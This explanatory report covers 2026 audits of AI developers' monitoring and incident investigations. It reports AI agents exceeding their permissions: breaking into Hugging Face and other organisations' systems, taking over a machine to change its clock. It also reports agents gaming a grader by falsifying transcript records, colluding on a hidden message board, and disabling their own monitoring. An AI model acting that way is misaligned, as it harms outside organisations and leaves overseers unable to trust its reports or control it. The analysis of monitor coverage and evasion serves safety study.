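Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports the organisations' estimate that 75–94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored may also have gone unreviewed between May and July. If the same proportion was missing from all eligible traffic, the monitors read roughly 68–85% of these agents' internal traffic.

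The researchers also found several vulnerabilities that agents could, in principle, have used to avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. Their findings show that gaps in coverage could persist for months in a system already in use. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so the findings don't describe the version OpenAI presented in October.

OpenAI first told the researchers that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. By 29 October, the company said it had fixed most of them and was still working on one, and METR corrected its notice. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The difference is small, but it shows that an independent organisation can publish a company's claim about its own repairs without anyone having checked it.

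The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it removed.

METR had been able to tell readers more about redactions earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the original chains of thought. METR could state that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. This at least told readers who couldn't see the removed passages whether METR thought they mattered.

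In early 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems (METR, 2026). He found several new vulnerabilities, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had stated those claims beforehand, so METR could assess whether each vulnerability affected them. The exercise also produced agent runs containing covert attacks, which Anthropic could use as planted cases to measure what its monitors catch, much as the shop could plant invented refunds.

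Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described systems that look for misuse by users. Like OpenAI's, these systems begin with activation probes and pass doubtful cases to a language model. Anthropic's examines the request and the answer together, while Google DeepMind's examines only the request. Checking only the request can work when the danger comes from the person asking, but it would miss the refund agent, because the customer made an ordinary request and it was the agent that departed from the expected path.

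### What a company's own data leave out

OpenAI is fairly frank about the limits of its monitoring data. *How we measure alignment* notes that the results depend on which tasks the agents do and which failures the monitors can detect. Rare failures may take a long time to appear. Comparing models is difficult because users and tasks change. Safeguards that block an action prevent the company from learning what the agent would have done next. OpenAI's staff use agents mainly for research, so a low rate of problems in their work might not mean a low rate in customer service.

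A fall in flags is also ambiguous, as it was with Astra, because the monitors may be detecting less. In November, OpenAI concluded from its study of chains of thought that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. If so, the reviewing model will lose some of its evidence as agents are given harder tasks.

In early October 2026, OpenAI found that agents had weakened its internal monitoring during routine tasks, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A monitor that is off can look the same as one that has found nothing, so a company should record whether each monitor is running and keep that record where the agents can't change it.

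OpenAI also uses AI auditors to find failures that ordinary work doesn't reveal. The auditors alter a task repeatedly to see whether a model will misbehave. They found models that used other people's credentials, fabricated replacement records without telling the user, and removed validation checks that blocked their progress. The last closely resembles the refund agent's edit, which also removed a check that kept the agent from finishing its task. Because the auditors try hard to provoke such behaviour, their findings show that it can happen but not how often it does.

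Tests may also differ from real work in unexpected ways. OpenAI found that models that often think about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they understated how often the models respected warnings.

In September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for reporting cases of misalignment, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports are credible about the failures they describe, since a company has little reason to invent failures, but these six can't show how many other cases there were.

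OpenAI's culture also affects how much to trust its reports. David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn and argued that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz quotes his view in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that the problem goes deeper than particular rules or laws. Robinson's statement doesn't identify an error in OpenAI's account of its monitoring, but it is a reason to want outside verification, particularly of claims that only the company can currently check.

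In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) of Apollo Research list six claims about monitoring that outsiders should test, beginning with coverage, capability and trust. Coverage means monitors run wherever a company uses agents internally, and evaluators could check it by comparing a list of workloads with the monitors' records. Capability means the monitors would detect agents operating outside the company's control. Testing this requires realistic staged incidents, which a capable model might recognise as tests. Trust in the monitor may be the hardest to establish, because developers often build monitors from their own models, which may share the agents' blind spots.

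## What incident investigations learned from agents' reasoning

An incident investigation is a post-hoc review with far more time and staff than a shop would spend reviewing one refund. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had broken into other organisations' systems. The reports that followed show what people can learn from reading agents' reasoning, and how late they sometimes read it.

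### The Hugging Face intrusion

Two reports from 26 August describe how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's technical report mainly covers the systems involved, while METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher wrote the METR report after six days at OpenAI's offices. Their investigation was separate from the two organisations' test of OpenAI's monitoring.

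The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. They were meant to work in isolation, but they shared a store of software packages. In May, agents in training runs had begun leaving each other notes in this store, and an internal team noticed. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the store, and a security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

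On 4 July, the agents' traffic caused an outage of the store. This time responders found unauthorised accounts, took the store offline, rebuilt it and fixed the weakness the agents had used. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board by the following afternoon.

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main board, and they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. On 11 July, agents got Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal data and then to run the agents' commands, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of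 the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the others on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's next alert, on 19 July, was for different activity by agents moving through OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating that alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

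OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning were not running on these tests. The company says that its August monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, and it later tested this claim by replay. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, concludes that monitoring was absent rather than "tried and found wanting", which is true of automated monitoring of the reasoning. But people had reviewed alerts about these agents on 27 June and 5 July, and according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. The responders in June knew about the message board, so they failed in judging what it meant and acting on it.

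### What the reasoning added

Hugging Face had only its own records to work from. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events but could not tell which model was behind them. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical account concluded from the agents' behaviour that they were mapping out what they could do rather than trying to break things. Fortune (2026), which quotes him, says their motive was to find answers to the test. OpenAI's report similarly says that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

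METR read the agents' reasoning and messages and concluded instead that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a grader worked, for example from records of other test runs, and less to steal answers. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that a grader would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it.

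OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed. They therefore carried out much of the attack because of a mistaken belief, which no one could have discovered from Hugging Face's 17,000 events.

METR's explanation seems better supported. Agents that wanted only answers would have had little reason to continue once they could generate flags. The agents also gave the same explanation in their messages to each other as in their private reasoning. OpenAI's evidence that agents downloaded private benchmark data fits either motive, because such data could contain solutions or clues about grading. But METR says only that the motive it proposes "seemed" primary, and that motive didn't hold equally for every agent. One agent that coordinated much of the earlier cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it had to attack.

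The remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they want answers, a company can hide the answers better, but if they are trying to fool a grader because they can't do the task, the company should also remove impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The reasoning also showed that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. A monitor would have had a good chance of catching this divergence between reasoning and instruction, since the agents wrote it down.

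### How METR read the records

OpenAI gave METR the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each had only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and select passages for the investigators to check. This used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI, or around $300 per transcript.

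The selection of transcripts mattered. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limitations of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 found by a simpler search for agents that had used the board. To check whether these were nearly complete, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The shop could run a similar check by drawing label changes from its database and looking for them in the refund agent's trajectories.

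The AI readers were much less reliable than the data. One missed a large part of the data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader never clearly said that this was deceptive. METR had a second AI reader review the case, and it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

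This looks like a case, in a real investigation, of the blind spot that agents and monitors might share. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies from it, but METR could not rule out that it misled them on purpose. METR expects its analysis to contain other errors, but points out that people could not have done the same work in six days without AI.

### Records that the agents had altered

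The agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, so they tried to falsify them. Some developed a way to make one command appear in the record while another ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such falsified steps. All the falsified steps METR found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR can't rule out subtler cases, because a good forgery would be hard to notice.

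OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered results in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may mean that agents could not edit the log itself, which would still have accurately recorded a faked result. The difference matters little to a reviewer, because either way the transcript gives a false account of what ran.

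The agents made little effort to falsify their chains of thought. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that they may have learned in training that graders don't look at the reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, keeping the reasoning out of the reward helped preserve the evidence that explained the attack.

Henry objects that the investigators mostly had the system's description of itself. This is somewhat overstated, since METR could compare the transcripts with the board's stored contents, and Hugging Face had its own records of the intrusion. He also objects that neither report mentions anyone examining the model's internal states. That is a fair point, although he accepts that the methods for doing so are still immature.

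A more serious gap is that nobody could run the research model again. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and says its own researchers had no access either. With access, investigators could have tested whether the belief about the grader drove the attack by telling the agents that nobody would read their transcripts and seeing whether they still attacked Hugging Face. Cutting off access was a sensible precaution, but it made the explanation harder to confirm.

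### Anthropic's evaluation breaches

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review old transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the transcripts showed Claude models reaching the internet and gaining unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

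The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that were affected, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading runs at random would have needed to read about 70,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Anthropic could do better than random reading because it knew what to look for. According to PBS, Anthropic searched specifically for signs that a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. This search was well suited to finding that problem, but it might have missed misconduct that stayed inside the environment.

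Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems in January. Anthropic did not discover it until August.

The agents' reasoning revealed differences between models that had acted similarly. CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet but decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the system date was in 2026. An unreleased model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. An organisation's network logs might show little difference between the first two models. But Opus 4.7 needs training to stop when it recognises that a target is real, while Mythos 5 needs a better way to tell whether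 a target is real, and perhaps an instruction to stop when in doubt.

Mythos 5's explanation has the same weakness as the refund agent's explanation about the dented box. Anthropic could test whether the date mattered by running the model again with a different date, in an environment that is actually sealed.

### How long detection took

The delays in the table run from the event itself, except where the table gives the time since an alert. A dash means no figure is available.

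| Case | Detection by the developer | Human review | Notice to those affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | 8 days | Responders began stopping the tests within 6 hours of the alert | 9 days |
| Anthropic's first three breaches, the earliest in April | About 3 months for the earliest | – | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth case, in January | About 7 months | – | – |

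State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) gives the April date. Anthropic found the first three breaches and told the organisations within about a week of starting to look, according to CyberScoop, so almost all of the delay came before anyone looked.

Hugging Face was unaware for less than the nine days, since it had already cut off the agents a week before OpenAI contacted it about them. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed the breaches, and learned of them only because the company responsible read its own records and told them.

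Another OpenAI case shows that a company can also be slow to report an incident after detecting it. An agent opened non-public Medicare files in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. The delay in reporting is harder to excuse than the delay in detection, because the government couldn't assess the exposure or limit the damage until it knew.

### What the reviews achieved

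Review did very little to limit the harm to outsiders. Hugging Face ended the intrusion itself. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests when it began its review, which could prevent further breaches but not undo those in April. OpenAI's responders did stop the agents moving through its own network on 19 July, but a security tool that monitors system activity had raised the alert, and the agents' reasoning played no part in the detection.

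The reviews were much better at explaining what had happened. Without the reasoning, OpenAI would know how its agents got out but not that they were trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist.

Fixes worked poorly when they blocked only the route the agents had used. After the July outage, OpenAI closed the weakness that had given agents administrator rights, but the agents soon found other ways to communicate and reach the internet. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used the reasoning from past training runs to look for the origin of the behaviour. In one run, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but its tools could not set one. The agent took control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

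This is probably the most useful thing OpenAI learned from the reasoning, because it points to a cause that the company can change. But the finding is OpenAI's own, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned corrections would work. In September, a model escaped from another training environment and the new monitors caught the escape, which suggests that detection had improved more than prevention.

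Accountability is the least settled result. The companies published what happened and accepted that their own agents had done it. The Record reported in July that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### Whether unreadable reasoning undermines accountability

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not give up the ability to scrutinise their systems in order to make them more capable. They write in the context of the summer's incidents, which can also be used to test the claim about accountability. Holding someone to account for an agent's act involves finding out whose agent it was, why it acted, and what the people in charge knew beforehand.

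In the Hugging Face case, investigators could identify OpenAI as the agents' owner from matching credentials and an OpenAI server name in Hugging Face's records. The agents would have left this evidence even if they had written no reasoning.

The reasoning matters far more for establishing why an agent acted. Anthropic could use it to distinguish a model that knowingly attacked real systems from one that apparently convinced itself they were simulated. Without any written reasoning, Anthropic, a court or a regulator could only have guessed why each model acted. O'Keefe and Winter's claim holds up well on this point.

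The evidence of what the company knew comes mostly from records of its staff. The federal computer-crime law covers intentional or knowing access, so a company could reply that it did not know what its agents would do, as Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* points out. In civil cases, California's AB 316 prevents a defendant from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but still allows arguments about whether the harm was foreseeable. The response to the 27 June alert could be better evidence of foreseeability than any chain of thought, because it shows that staff knew two weeks before the attack that agents were using the package store to communicate and to move through the network.

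It also shows a failure of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracing. The responders knew about the board, but the leaders who could have kept the tests closed did not understand its importance. More readable reasoning would not have solved this unless someone had explained to the leaders what it meant.

In these cases, the failure to read the agents' reasoning did more damage than any difficulty in understanding it. The research model often wrote explicitly about its attempts to deceive the grader, and a monitor could have read what it wrote. When models write as little as GPT-6 Astra sometimes does, future investigators may find fewer explanations, and O'Keefe and Winter's concern will matter more.

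Investigators can use an agent's readable reasoning only if the developer has kept it. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. Anthropic could find a January breach in August only because it still had the transcripts.

### Cases and records that are missing

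Incident reports include only the cases that someone found. O'Keefe and Winter mention that OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, which independent researchers discovered only recently. Together with Anthropic's fourth case, this suggests that the list was incomplete when the companies made their July disclosures, and it may still be. The delays in the table are also probably shorter than for incidents in general, because the table leaves out cases nobody has found yet.

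The organisation under investigation usually controls the evidence. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which left out all of the May activity and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. METR could request data but not retrieve it directly. METR's private report contained more than 100 passages of original reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

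METR also says it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

METR had earlier set out what a fuller investigation should cover, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and which training had reinforced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that such an investigation could take weeks or months, compared with the six days it had at OpenAI.

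The cases are also a poor guide to ordinary agents because they come from tests that switched off some of the usual safeguards and required models to attack software. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. The shop's refund agent works under conditions closer to those of the public products. But its label edit would cause no outage, trigger no security alert and leave no victim with network logs, so it would lack the signals that exposed the Hugging Face intrusion.
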